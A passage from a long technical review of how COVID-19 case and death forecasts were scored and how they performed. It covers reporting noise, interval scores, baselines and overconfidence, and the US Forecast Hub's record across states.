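Daily noise can cause this kind of error because forecasters have to estimate the growth rate from noisy reports. If an epidemic is level at 1,000 cases a day and r = 10, an exponential trend fitted to 21 days of reports gives a growth rate with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points a day. An error of that size would put the forecast for the fourth week about 50% too high or a third too low. The noise in the fourth week's own reports adds only 12%.

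So noise can make a month-ahead forecast too vague or inaccurate to be useful, even if the epidemic goes on exactly as before. With the right noise model, the interval includes this uncertainty, and its coverage should still be close to 95%. Noise makes an otherwise good model's forecasts overconfident only if the model makes a bad assumption about the noise. For example, if it assumed Poisson noise instead of negative binomial, the stated standard error of the growth rate would be about a tenth of the true one, and the interval would usually miss.

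### Removing delays from first-wave data

Ma, Van Mieghem and Kitsak (2023) reported the largest benefit from cleaner data. In *Reporting delays*, they found that removing delays could reduce forecast error by up to 50%. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2024) give the same figure in the journal version. The study covers the first wave in Italy, Spain, Germany, Denmark, Romania, Turkey, the Chinese province of Hubei and its capital, Wuhan.

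The method relies on the SIRD model, which is an SIR model with a compartment for deaths. In this model, a fixed fraction of infectious people recover each day and another fixed fraction die, so the number of infectious people, daily recoveries and daily deaths should all peak together. In Spain's data, daily deaths peaked on April 1, 2020, and the number of infectious people peaked 22 days later. Ma and colleagues attribute such gaps to different reporting delays for infections, recoveries and deaths. They tried ten million combinations of delay distributions and kept the one that made the three series most strongly correlated after its delays were removed. In tests on 50 simulated epidemics, the inferred differences between delays were off by about two days.

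To measure the benefit, they fitted the SIRD model once to the published data and once to the corrected data. They then put the delays back into the forecast from the corrected data to compare both forecasts with what health authorities later reported. The correction nearly halved the error in Denmark, improved the forecasts substantially in Spain and slightly in Germany, and hardly changed them in Wuhan and Hubei. Testing in the Chinese regions expanded so quickly during the wave that a single delay distribution may not have fitted the whole period. Hubei's testing capacity rose from 200 to 2,000 people a day by January 27, 2020.

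The 50% is thus the best regional result, but cleaner data may not fully explain it. The SIRD equations allow no lag between the peak in infectious people and the peak in deaths, whereas in MechBayes people die about 25 days after they stop being infectious. The reporting delays that the method infers can include this kind of model error. Some of them are also hard to believe, such as those for infections in Hubei, which have a standard deviation of 79 days.

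Ma and colleagues suggest using the correlation achieved among the corrected series as an early sign of whether the correction will help. Denmark, which gained the most from the correction, reached 0.72 on their scale, where 1 is perfect. That is only slightly higher than Hubei at 0.71 and Romania at 0.70, neither of which gained much. Wuhan, which also didn't gain much, reached 0.63.

The study included no US region and no later wave. It scored only single-curve forecasts, so it provides no evidence about prediction intervals. Its method also needs recovery counts, which mostly came from hospital discharges, though Germany's health authority estimated them with an unexplained algorithm. Fixed reporting delays should matter less for forecasts like the Hub's, which used reports to predict later reports, because the same shift applied to both. Even in this study, forecast error after the correction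 was closely correlated with how badly the SIRD model fitted the earlier data (r = 0.89).

### Testing noise as the explanation

If reporting noise were the main reason for poor month-ahead forecasts, removing it should improve them. Nash and colleagues tested this for noise within the week, using data from 13 states with about 45% of the US population. Their model calculates each day's expected cases as R times a weighted sum of recent days' cases. It estimates R from the last ten days and holds it constant for 28 days. The model has no compartments, but while few people are immune, this is much like running an SIR model forward with a constant transmission rate.

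The model was run on the published daily reports and again on daily counts rebuilt from weekly totals. The rebuilding algorithm first spreads each week's cases evenly over its days and estimates R. It then redistributes the cases along the growth curve implied by R, and repeats the estimation and redistribution until the result settles. This removes the daily spikes and troughs but keeps every weekly total.

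The forecasts started on every day of the week between March 2020 and February 2022. With small exceptions, they were almost equally accurate with either series in each of the four weeks. With both series, they became less accurate further ahead. Forecasts from the published reports were slightly more accurate in the first months of the pandemic, but in North Dakota they were consistently less accurate when they started from Friday or Sunday data.

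This is good evidence that noise within the week was not the problem, at least for a model that averages over ten days. The test leaves out the most irregular reporting, because Nash and colleagues chose states with mostly daily reports and dropped forecasts where they suspected gaps. It also does not cover errors that alter the weekly totals.

Lopez and colleagues tested whether two such errors affected their evaluation of the Hub's case forecasts. To find outliers, they ran three detection algorithms over 21-day windows and flagged a daily count if at least two agreed. About 3% of weeks, counted separately for each state, had a flagged day. They removed those weeks and the weeks right after them, then repeated their regression of forecast scores on epidemic phase, and the results were comparable. They separately removed every week whose count had changed between the first report and April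 2, 2022, and the results were essentially the same.

The outlier check is less conclusive for forecasts four weeks ahead than for shorter ones. The weeks in the regression appear to be the ones being forecast. If so, a four-week forecast made just after a backlog stayed in the analysis, even though the backlog may have distorted the fit. Still, outliers were so rare that they would have had to worsen forecasts enormously to explain the overall record.

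The direction of the errors is also hard to explain by random noise, which should make forecasts too high about as often as too low. Lopez and colleagues found that teams generally predicted too few cases while an epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking, as happens when models are slow to pick up changes in transmission.

The US evidence suggests that weekday cycles, outliers and revisions were not the main cause of poor month-ahead forecasts. Lopez and colleagues still think that more timely and consistent reports would probably have improved the forecasts. Cleaning the data also took effort that teams could have spent on their models.

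Neither US test rules out changes in the share of infections detected. Such a change produces no outlier, needs no later revision and still affects weekly totals. It can also happen after a forecast is made, so a team that predicts infections perfectly will still miss the reported count if people switch to home tests that nobody reports. Based on US estimates for late 2020, a rise in detection from the bottom of its national range to the top within four weeks would have increased reported cases by 46%, much less than the fourfold increase over the same period in a wave where infections double every two weeks.

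## How calibration and accuracy are measured

One missed forecast is weak evidence about a team, because even a perfectly calibrated team's 95% intervals miss one reported value in twenty. Evaluators therefore score many forecasts together. They check how well the stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies (calibration) and how close the forecasts came to the reported values (accuracy). Evaluators can measure each in several ways, and their choice can change which team ranks first.

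### Coverage and sharpness

If a team's 95% intervals have only 76% coverage, they are too narrow, in the wrong place, or both.

High coverage is easy to achieve. A team could give every state an interval from zero to its entire population and never miss, but a hospital could not use that forecast to plan staffing. A team could also reach exactly 95% coverage without knowing anything about the epidemic, by giving that interval in 19 weeks out of 20 and an impossible one, such as minus two to minus one cases, in the other week.

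These intervals lack sharpness, which means narrowness. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so an evaluator can measure it before the outcome is known. In *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023) measured sharpness by how far a model's simulated counts typically lay from their median, and reported coverage separately. A narrow interval that misses the outcome is misleading, so forecasters usually aim for the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

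Coverage also doesn't show the direction of the misses. The seven quantiles of a case forecast in the Forecast Hub divide the possible counts into eight bins. If a team's forecasts are calibrated, the reported counts should fall into these bins 2.5%, 7.5%, 15%, 25%, 25%, 15%, 7.5% and 2.5% of the time, from lowest to highest. Too many counts in both outer bins mean the intervals are too narrow, while too many in the upper bins alone mean the forecasts are too low.

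### The weighted interval score

The Hub needed a single number that accounted for both the width of prediction intervals and their misses. It adopted the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) described in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater data, calls WIS the de facto standard in the field.

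The WIS is built from interval scores. For an interval that runs from l to u and should miss a fraction α of the time, and a reported count y, the interval score is

IS(α) = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0)

The first term is the width of the interval. The others are penalties for a reported count below or above the interval, and at most one of them applies. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each case by which the count misses the interval adds 40 points to the score. For a 50% interval, each case adds 4 points.

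These penalties give forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a team is considering raising the upper limit of its 95% interval by one case. That always adds one point for width, but it reduces the penalty by 40 points if the reported number turns out to be above the limit. The two balance when the team believes the chance of such a report is 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is the chance that the upper limit of a 95% interval is meant to leave above it. Statisticians call such a score proper, meaning that forecasters cannot expect to do better by reporting something other than what they believe.

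The WIS combines the interval scores for K intervals with the distance between the report and the median, m:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + (α₁/2) × IS(α₁) + … + (αₖ/2) × IS(αₖ)] / (K + ½)

The weighted interval score (WIS) is calculated from a forecast's prediction intervals. The Hub's case forecasts have three intervals and its death forecasts have eleven. The score is in cases or deaths, and lower is better. If a team gives only a single number, the WIS is the absolute error.

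For example, two forecasts of a state's weekly cases might both have a median of 1,000. Forecast A has a 50% interval of 900 to 1,100 and a 95% interval of 700 to 1,400. Forecast B is less sharp, with a 50% interval of 700 to 1,500 and a 95% interval of 400 to 2,500. With two intervals, the divisor is 2.5.

| Part of the score | A, if 1,800 cases occur | B, if 1,800 cases occur | A, if 1,000 cases occur | B, if 1,000 cases occur |
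|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ × distance from median | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 × score of 50% interval | 750 | 500 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.025 × score of 95% interval | 417.5 | 52.5 | 17.5 | 52.5 |
| Sum | 1,567.5 | 952.5 | 67.5 | 252.5 |
| WIS (sum ÷ 2.5) | 627 | 381 | 27 | 101 |

When the reported case count equals the forecast median, the score depends only on interval width, so A's narrow intervals add 27 points and B's wide ones add 101. When 1,800 cases occur, those amounts stay the same and the rest of each score (600 for A and 280 for B) is a penalty for predicting too few. Evaluators often publish the width, underprediction and overprediction parts separately, because two teams with the same weighted interval score can have opposite faults.

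Forecast A scores better than forecast B for any reported count between 715 and 1,285. Above 1,285, B scores better, even though A's 95% interval includes counts up to 1,400.

The WIS penalizes overconfidence fairly lightly. If every week brings either 1,000 or 1,800 cases, A has the lower average WIS as long as 1,800 occurs less than about 23% of the time. But A gives only a 2.5% chance of more than 1,400 cases, so a team could underestimate the risk of a surge by a factor of nine and still score better than B.

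An older measure, the logarithmic score, penalises such misses more heavily. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts when 190 cases occur, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The logarithmic score slightly favours the first, because its wider spread made 190 a little less improbable. The WIS favours the second, because it was closer to 190. *Correction* (2022), by Bracher, Ray and colleagues, gives the second a WIS of 88.9 and the first 105.3, where lower is better. The second would also have been somewhat more useful for planning hospital beds, since a planner preparing for its 95th percentile would have had 128 beds ready instead of 118, though both are far too few.

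Among 26 models that forecast influenza in the 2016/2017 season, Bracher and colleagues found two with comparatively good interval scores and exceptionally poor logarithmic scores. The two models' central estimates were fairly accurate, but the models gave far too little probability to extreme outcomes. The Hub could not use the logarithmic score, because a set of quantiles does not determine the probability of each count beyond the outermost quantile. A good WIS therefore does not guarantee trustworthy intervals, and evaluators need to report coverage with it.

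### The baseline and relative WIS

A WIS of 381 would be poor for Wyoming in a quiet month but excellent for California in January 2021, so evaluators compare each team's forecasts with a baseline that requires no knowledge of epidemics. The Hub's baseline uses the latest weekly count as its median for each of the next four weeks and bases its intervals on past week-to-week changes in the count.

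The baseline is harder to beat at some times than at others. Lopez and colleagues found that it did relatively well for cases around peaks, when a flat forecast is close to the truth. It did worse during rises and falls, and in the troughs between waves, where its intervals were too wide. Cramer and colleagues found that the baseline's largest errors on deaths tended to follow reporting backlogs. The baseline carries a false spike forward as the forecast for the next four weeks, so a team gains an advantage over it just by cleaning the data.

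Teams also submitted forecasts for different weeks and states, so a plain average would favour those that skipped the hard ones. Relative WIS corrects for this in three steps, which Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, and *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) describe with small variations:

1. For each pair of models, take only the forecasts that both submitted and divide one model's mean WIS by the other's.
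2. For each model, take the geometric mean of all its ratios.
3. Divide the result by the baseline's, so that the baseline scores exactly 1.

Suppose a period has equal numbers of quiet weeks and wave weeks, and the baseline's WIS is 50 in quiet weeks and 500 in wave weeks. Model X submits every week and scores 40 and 400. Model Y submits only in quiet weeks and scores 45. The plain averages are 275 for the baseline, 220 for X and 45 for Y, which makes Y look almost five times better than X. The pairwise comparison sets Y's 45 against the quiet-week scores of X (40) and the baseline (50), and gives a relative WIS of 0.8 for X and 0.9 for Y.

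The adjustment can't show how Y would have done in a wave. This matters because LNQ-ens1, which outperformed the other case forecasts on most metrics, stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* by scoring all models on the same observations. But of 2,666 observations of weekly state deaths in 2021, only 1,313 had forecasts from all 27 candidate models. These included none from the last five weeks of the year and very few from the first seven, both periods with many deaths. Colonna and colleagues dropped two models to raise the number to 1,572, but 18 weeks were still missing entirely.

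A relative WIS also depends on the baseline. *EpiFlow* uses ARIMA, a statistical model that extrapolates from a series' own past, so a score of 0.9 there does not mean the same as 0.9 in the Hub's evaluations. A model can have a relative WIS below 1 even if its intervals are badly overconfident. One of the models of deaths that Cramer and colleagues evaluated scored 0.75, although its 95% intervals contained only 52% of the observed values.

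### Absolute, percentage and logarithmic errors

Many tests of single models report only the error of the central forecast. The absolute error is the difference between forecast and report. The percentage error divides that difference by the report. A logarithmic error is the difference between the logarithms of the two, so it depends only on their ratio. The three can rank the same mistakes very differently:

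| | Missed upturn: forecast 1,000, reported 3,000 | Missed peak: forecast 60,000, reported 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Percentage error | 67% | 100% |
| Logarithmic error | 1.10 | 0.69 |

The absolute error for the missed peak is fifteen times that for the missed upturn. Averages of absolute errors therefore mostly reflect large states and the weeks around peaks, as do averages of the WIS. In European data, Bosse and colleagues' regression implies that when a four-week-ahead case forecast was ten times as large, its WIS was about seven times as high. Bracher and colleagues consider this emphasis reasonable because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a more serious failure than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, even though the percentage error is the same.

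Percentage errors have a different bias, which favors low forecasts. A forecast can be at most 100% too low, but it can be too high by any percentage. Suppose a forecaster believes that 500 and 2,000 cases are equally likely. Forecasting 500 gives an average percentage error of 37.5%, and forecasting 2,000 gives 150%, so a forecaster judged on percentage error should choose 500. The measure puts most weight on weeks in which reports fall well below the forecast, as they do after a missed peak. In small states, a difference of a few cases can produce a very large percentage error.

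Logarithmic errors treat a forecast of half the reported number and one of twice that number as equally wrong. Bosse and colleagues show that if cases grow exponentially, the logarithmic error equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. In the earlier example, a growth rate two percentage points a day too high puts the forecast 75% too high after 28 days, which is a logarithmic error of 0.56. A growth rate too low by the same amount gives a logarithmic error of the same size, but the forecast is only 43% too low. Absolute error therefore penalizes underestimating growth less than overestimating it.

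Evaluators can also compute the WIS on a log scale by taking the logarithm of every quantile and of the reported value before scoring. When Bosse and colleagues did this for the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, failures to predict an upturn from low numbers counted for more and missed peaks for less. The order of models on a single forecast mostly stayed the same, but their average rankings changed noticeably. The two versions of the score agreed less at longer horizons, so the choice of scale matters more for month-ahead forecasts than for week-ahead ones.

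The order of the steps also matters. Taking the logarithm of the WIS itself gives an improper score. In Bosse and colleagues' example, a forecaster scores best by stating 90% of the true spread. Lopez and colleagues used logged WIS values to compare epidemic phases, so their comparison may slightly favor overconfident teams. Because zero has no logarithm, analysts usually add one to every number first, but very small counts can still have too much influence.

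The best measure depends on what the forecast is for. A hospital running out of beds needs small absolute errors at the peak, while a health department deciding when to warn the public needs early notice of an upturn. *When are predictions useful?* (Marshall, Parker and Gardner, 2024) proposes extending the WIS with a threshold that reflects how the forecast will be used.

### The overconfidence factor

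Coverage of 85% for a 95% interval may sound like a minor shortfall, but it means that 15% of reports fell outside instead of 5%. Picard and Osthus (2022), in *Forecast Intervals for Infectious Disease Models*, express this as an overconfidence factor:

overconfidence factor = (1 − actual coverage) / (1 − stated coverage)

In this example, the factor is 3, meaning the intervals missed three times as often as they should have. A calibrated forecaster has a factor of about 1, and an overly cautious one has a factor below 1.

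Picard and Osthus calculated the factor for 20 models that regularly sent forecasts of cumulative deaths in at least 49 states to the Hub between June 2020 and March 2021. Nearly all were overconfident at the 95% and 98% levels. Factors between 3 and 10 were typical, and many exceeded 10. For a 95% interval, a factor of 3 means 85% coverage and a factor of 10 means 50%. The models with narrow intervals were no more accurate than those with wide ones.

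These forecasts were for one week ahead, so they are not direct evidence about month-ahead forecasts. They predicted cumulative rather than weekly deaths, but this makes little difference at one week, because the cumulative figure is just that week's deaths plus a total that is already known.

The highest possible factor, reached when intervals always miss, is 2 at the 50% level, 20 at the 95% level and 50 at the 98% level. Picard and Osthus found that overconfidence worsened as the stated level rose, but factors at different levels aren't directly comparable. A factor of 3 at the 98% level means 94% coverage, which many users would accept.

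### Why thousands of forecasts are far fewer tests

Picard and Osthus calculated each factor from about 2,000 forecasts, and they call the evidence for overconfidence overwhelming. But the forecasts are not independent, because states go through the same waves. A team that misses a new variant's rise in Ohio will probably miss it in Indiana as well. Chance can therefore move a calibrated team's coverage by more than the half a percentage point or so expected if the forecasts were independent.

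If the errors for any two of 50 states in a given week have a correlation of ρ, the average of all 50 errors carries as much information as 50/(1 + 49ρ) independent errors, or about three when ρ is 0.3. Lopez and colleagues found some direct evidence that neighbouring states are similar. Moran's I for the Hub ensemble's relative WIS was 0.36, where a value near 0 means no geographic pattern and 1 means a very strong one. They point out that the spread of the virus makes such correlation likely however good the forecasts are.

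Forecast errors are also correlated over time. Four-week forecasts filed on October 12, 2020, and a week later both depend on what happens between October 18 and November 7. If people change their behaviour during the last week of October, several successive forecasts will miss for the same reason. The four weekly predictions in a single submission are also linked, since they usually start from the same estimate of current growth.

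Lopez and colleagues evaluated case forecasts from 73 weekly submission dates. A team that submitted every week for all 50 states and four horizons would have filed 14,600 state forecasts. But 73 weeks contain only 18 non-overlapping four-week periods, and the country had only a few large waves in that time. A model that suited the winter of 2020 by chance could score well on thousands of forecasts without being any better at forecasting the spread of the next variant.

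Large effects can still be detectable after this correction, but small differences between models are much less certain. Even if Picard and Osthus's 2,000 forecasts carried only as much information as 30 independent ones, 85% coverage would still be about 2.5 standard errors below 95%, and nearly all the models erred in the same direction.

Formal calibration tests can mislead if they treat overlapping weeks as independent. Colonna and colleagues made this assumption when they tested calibration in each state. They sorted weekly reports into six bins, which should hold 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the reports. If the bins contain 4, 6, 8, 8, 6 and 8 reports out of 40, for example, the test gives a p-value of about 0.02, and an analyst using the usual threshold of 0.05 would reject the model as miscalibrated. But if the 40 overlapping weeks carry only as much information as 10 independent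 ones, the same proportions give a p-value of about 0.64, which is no evidence against the model.

Bracher and colleagues note that the Diebold–Mariano test, the most common test for comparing two forecasters, has no widely accepted extension to many locations at once. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) averages scores across municipalities and then estimates uncertainty by resampling blocks of three consecutive months, which keeps neighbouring months together. A year and a half of US data would provide about six such blocks. Relative WIS does not include a significance test, so a gap between 0.80 and 0.85 may be due to chance.

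### Averages and turning points

Most weeks of an epidemic are fairly uneventful, so a good average can hide failure when forecasts matter most. If a team's 95% intervals cover 98% of reports in the quiet four-fifths of weeks and 60% in the rest, its overall coverage is 90%. The Hub's ensemble forecasts of deaths also had 90% coverage overall, but Cramer and colleagues found coverage below 80% in selected waves in North Dakota and Florida. In waves in Louisiana and Michigan, coverage was at least 95%, but only because the intervals were very wide. As with cases, the median forecasts lagged behind the trend both when deaths were rising and when they were falling.

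Scoring only the weeks in which the trend turned rewards teams that predict turns all the time. Suppose a state has 1,000 cases a week, and in 10 of 100 weeks the number is about to double. One forecaster always predicts 2,000 and another always predicts 1,000, so neither can tell when a doubling is coming. Scored only on the 10 weeks before a doubling, the first is perfect and the second is off by 1,000 every time. Over all 100 weeks, the first has an average error of 900 and the second 100. Cramer and colleagues warn of this effect and say that it is difficult to adapt proper scores to give credit both for weeks when the trend turns and for weeks when it doesn't.

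Lopez and colleagues sorted weeks by the estimated reproduction number in the week being forecast, which nobody knew when the forecasts were made. Their results for rising weeks alone could therefore favour a team that always predicts a rise. They also report results for peak, falling and trough weeks, in which such a team would do badly. Choosing weeks by what was known on the forecast date avoids the problem, for example by scoring every forecast made when cases had already risen for two weeks.

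## The record of real-time forecasts across US states

Between July 28, 2020, and December 21, 2021, 67 teams sent the Forecast Hub about 15 million forecasts of weekly cases. Lopez and colleagues compared 9.7 million of them with the counts that health departments later reported. Most of those were for single counties. About 280,000 were for states, territories or the District of Columbia, and about 5,000 were for the whole country.

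A model qualified if it provided a complete set of quantiles for each of the next four weeks and submitted forecasts in at least half of the weeks evaluated. For the state-level comparison, it also had to cover at least 50 states and territories. Twenty-six models from 24 teams qualified for at least one geographic level, including two simple reference models and four ensembles. These rules make the comparison fairer, but they may also make case forecasts look more accurate than they were, because a team whose forecasts keep failing has a reason to stop submitting.

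### Case forecasts and the baseline

Seven of 22 models beat the Hub's flat baseline on relative WIS at the state level, and 11, or about half, beat it at the national level. Lopez and colleagues write in their abstract that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline, but their state-level count contradicts this, and they write in their discussion that few teams did. In their regression adjusting for the number of cases, seven models scored better than the baseline and eight scored worse.

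Six models beat the baseline at both the state and the national level. Two of them, LNQ-ens1 and the Hub's own ensemble, combine several models. Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024) sorted the Hub's models by type in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, which helps to classify the other four. Among these, LANL-GrowthRate is a statistical model of how infections grow, USC-SI_kJalpha has an SIR structure but learns its parameters through fast linear regressions, and Microsoft-DeepSTIA combines an SEIR model with a deep neural network.

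The last of the six, CU-select from Columbia University, is the only conventional compartmental model among them. The team ran this SEIR model of linked counties under several assumptions about future contact rates, and each week submitted the version it found most plausible. The team's judgement may therefore have contributed as much to the model's good scores as the equations did.

Most teams' intervals were far too narrow. LNQ-ens1 was the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of reported counts at every geographic level. The lowest coverage for any model was 23%, which means reported counts fell outside the intervals about 15 times as often as they should have. The 50% intervals were also too narrow, containing at most 36% of reported counts for any model at any level.

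These figures average over all four weekly horizons. Lopez and colleagues found that coverage, calibration and WIS were worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead, so the averages make month-ahead forecasts look better than they were.

Results also varied by place. Only LNQ-ens1 and the Hub ensemble did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory they covered. The baseline was relatively hard to beat in Colorado and Kansas and relatively easy to beat in Mississippi and West Virginia. Most models did better relative to the baseline in larger populations. Lopez and colleagues think this is because chance matters more where there are fewer cases. They suggest better local forecasts may need models with explicit randomness, which a system of ODEs lacks.

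### Growth, peaks and decline

Lopez and colleagues classified a week as growth if a state's R had a 90% probability of being above 1, and as decline if it had a 90% probability of being below 1. They classified the weeks in between as peaks or troughs. They then compared each model's WIS in each epidemic phase with the baseline's average WIS over all phases, adjusting for the number of cases.

| Phase of the forecast week | WIS of most models against the baseline's average | 95% coverage | Usual error |
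|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Worse | Below 50% in three large waves | Too few cases |
| Peak | Better | Mostly below 95% | Too few cases for most teams, too many for several |
| Decline | Worse | Mostly below 95% | Too many cases |
| Trough | Better | Highest of the four for nearly all teams | Often a further decline that did not come |

The three waves were winter 2020, Delta and Omicron. Most teams forecast worst during the growth phase and second worst during the decline.

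The baseline beat most teams both while cases were rising and while they were falling, even though its flat forecast is bound to be wrong in those phases. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider intervals. Most teams would probably have scored better in these phases if they had kept their central forecasts and widened their intervals. LNQ-ens1 and the Hub ensemble were the only models that beat the baseline's average in all four phases, and LNQ-ens1 also had close to 95% coverage in each. But its forecasts ended before the Delta wave, so they covered fewer periods of rapid growth than those of most other models.

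Forecasters also rarely predicted a clear rise or fall. Lopez and colleagues counted a forecast as predicting a rise if its whole 50% interval lay above the latest reported count, so the forecasting team gave a rise at least a 75% chance. Only a minority of forecasts for weeks of growth predicted a rise by this standard. Predictions of a rise were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks, and many forecasts for troughs predicted a decline.

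Extending the recent trend produces this pattern. The epidemic is growing in the weeks before a peak, so a team that fits a transmission rate to those weeks and holds it constant will usually predict more growth.

### The end of the CDC's case forecasts

The CDC first posted the Hub's ensemble forecasts of cases on August 6, 2020. It routinely tracked their coverage and found problems within months. In November 2020, at the start of the winter wave, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the reported counts less than 50% of the time across states and territories, even one week ahead. In January 2021, the national ensemble missed a steep fall in cases, and the reported count was inside the 95% interval only for the first of the four weeks.

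Coverage fell again in later surges, and the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. The last set it posted had the worst (highest) WIS of the whole period at every geographic level, and in most places the reported counts fell outside the 95% intervals at all four horizons. The CDC decided to stop before the four-week results for that set were known.

These forecasts came just before the Omicron wave. Chharia and colleagues report that new US cases rose from about 100,000 a day on December 14, 2021, to more than 850,000 a day on January 14, 2022, doubling about every ten days. Even a forecast that cases would double in four weeks would have been too low by a factor of more than three.

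Lopez and colleagues concluded that case forecasts were not reliable enough to guide a pandemic response on their own. They recommended using the forecasts alongside reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and real-time estimates of R.

### Percentage errors four weeks ahead

Chharia and colleagues scored the same Hub's case forecasts by a simpler measure, the average percentage error of the central forecast. They compared 51 models between July 2020 and January 2022, focusing on forecasts four weeks ahead. A model needed forecasts for only a quarter of the dates in a period to qualify.

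The typical error was just under 25% one week ahead and about 50% four weeks ahead. Chharia and colleagues compared the models with two baselines. The Hub's flat forecast had an error of 48% at four weeks, and a straight-line extension of the change over the previous two weeks had an error of 54%. About two-thirds of the models failed to beat the flat baseline, and about one-third failed to beat the straight line. So roughly a third of the models had errors between 48% and 54%, only slightly better than the straight line.

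The share that failed to beat the flat baseline is close to the 15 out of 22 that Lopez and colleagues found. But both studies used the Hub's archive for nearly the same months, so the agreement mainly shows that the finding does not depend on the choice of score.

Chharia and colleagues also divided the pandemic into four waves and averaged the errors by type of model:

| Period | Flat baseline | Compartmental models | Machine-learning models | Compartmental models that beat both baselines |
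|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to August 2020 | 31% | 31% | 32% | 3 |
| September 2020 to mid-February 2021 | 37% | 45% | 44% | 4 |
| Mid-February to late July 2021 | 74% | 63% | 63% | 12 |
| Late July 2021 to mid-January 2022 | 47% | 92% | 44% | 6 |

Compartmental models did relatively well in the first summer, when only four models of any type beat both baselines and three of them were compartmental. In the last period, which includes the Delta and Omicron waves, compartmental models had a larger average error than any other type of model.

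Chharia and colleagues say their averages cover only successful models, which they define as those with a lower error than either baseline. That cannot be right for the last period, because the baselines had errors of 47% and 48%, and models with errors below 48% cannot average 92%. The averages probably cover all models of each type.

A few extreme forecasts can also dominate such an average. Models that Chharia and colleagues classed as hybrids of compartmental and machine-learning methods had an average error of 1,421% in the third period, although four of them beat both baselines. The 92% average for compartmental models may likewise come from a few very inaccurate models, since six others beat both baselines in the same period.

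The count of 12 successful compartmental models in the third period overstates their forecasting skill. The compartmental models include five versions of Columbia's model that differ only in their assumptions about future contacts, so some of the 12 may be near-duplicates. The flat baseline was also unusually easy to beat. When cases halve over four weeks, a flat forecast has an error of 100%, and any team that predicts some decline does better.

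Over the whole period, the Army Corps of Engineers' USACE-ERDC_SEIR was the best compartmental model, with an error of 31%. It adds compartments for unreported infections and isolated people to the SEIR system, and its priors came from subject-matter experts. Only a machine-learning model from the company IQVIA had a lower error, at 5%, but IQVIA submitted forecasts only for a short period in which cases never changed direction, and it stopped after the second wave. The other models also did not all forecast the same weeks, so their rankings have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

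Ensembles had significantly lower errors than the other model types over the whole period, though not significantly lower than the baselines. Compartmental and machine-learning models both did worse than the baselines on average. Chharia and colleagues concluded that no type was inherently better and that none of the models predicted the rapid rises.

### Forecasts of deaths

The record for deaths is much better. Cramer and colleagues evaluated forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Of 28 models, 18 had a lower WIS than the baseline. The Hub ensemble had the lowest relative WIS, at 0.61.

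At least eleven of the models are compartmental in a broad sense. The next table lists them with their scores for the 50 states, averaged over forecasts one to four weeks ahead. The last column compares the error of each model's median with the baseline's, so it does not account for the intervals.

| Model | Structure | 95% coverage | Relative WIS | Relative error of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
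| UMass-MechBayes | SEIR with a transmission rate that changes daily | 93% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Karlen-pypm | Day-by-day equations with long periods of constant transmission | 86% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| BPagano-RtDriven | SIR with a forecast of how R will change | 72% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | Age-structured populations linked by travel | 71% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| IHME-SEIR | SEIR | 59% | 0.79 | 0.82 |
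| CU-select | SEIR of linked counties | 72% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| CovidAnalytics-DELPHI | SEIR with undetected cases and a government response | 82% | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | SEIR of linked populations | 82% | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | SEIR with assumed future distancing | 34% | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | Linked regions with mobility data | 63% | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | SEIR with unreported cases and reopening | 31% | 1.37 | 1.21 |
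| *Hub baseline* | *Latest weekly count persists* | *88%* | *1.00* | *1.00* |
| *Hub ensemble* | *Combination of submitted models* | *90%* | *0.61* | *0.66* |

Eight of the eleven compartmental models beat the baseline, two of them by only 1%. All eleven models' 95% intervals contained the observed value less than 95% of the time. Median coverage was 72%, so the typical model's intervals missed between five and six times as often as they should have. Only MechBayes had better coverage than the baseline. UCLA-SuEIR's intervals missed 69% of the time, almost 14 times the intended rate.

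Some teams predicted deaths better than they estimated the uncertainty in their predictions. Covid19Sim-Simulator's median forecasts had errors 15% smaller than the baseline's, but its intervals were so narrow that its WIS was slightly worse. IHME-SEIR had a good relative WIS of 0.79, but its 95% intervals contained only 59% of the observed values.

Explicit assumptions about future behaviour did not obviously improve forecasts. CU-select, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI, Covid19Sim-Simulator and UCLA-SuEIR all made such assumptions, and none had a relative WIS better than 0.92. UCLA-SuEIR, for example, assumed that contact rates would rise as states reopened. MechBayes and Karlen-pypm carried current conditions forward and did best. But four models are not enough for a firm conclusion, and CU-select was one of the few models that beat the baseline on cases.

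Errors grew with the horizon. Averaged over all teams, the WIS for deaths was about 76% higher four weeks ahead than one week ahead. The baseline's WIS nearly doubled, from 35.8 to 70.1, so the models' advantage over it increased. Eleven models beat the baseline one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead. At one week, a team has to improve on a number that is only a few days old, so an epidemic model can help only a little.

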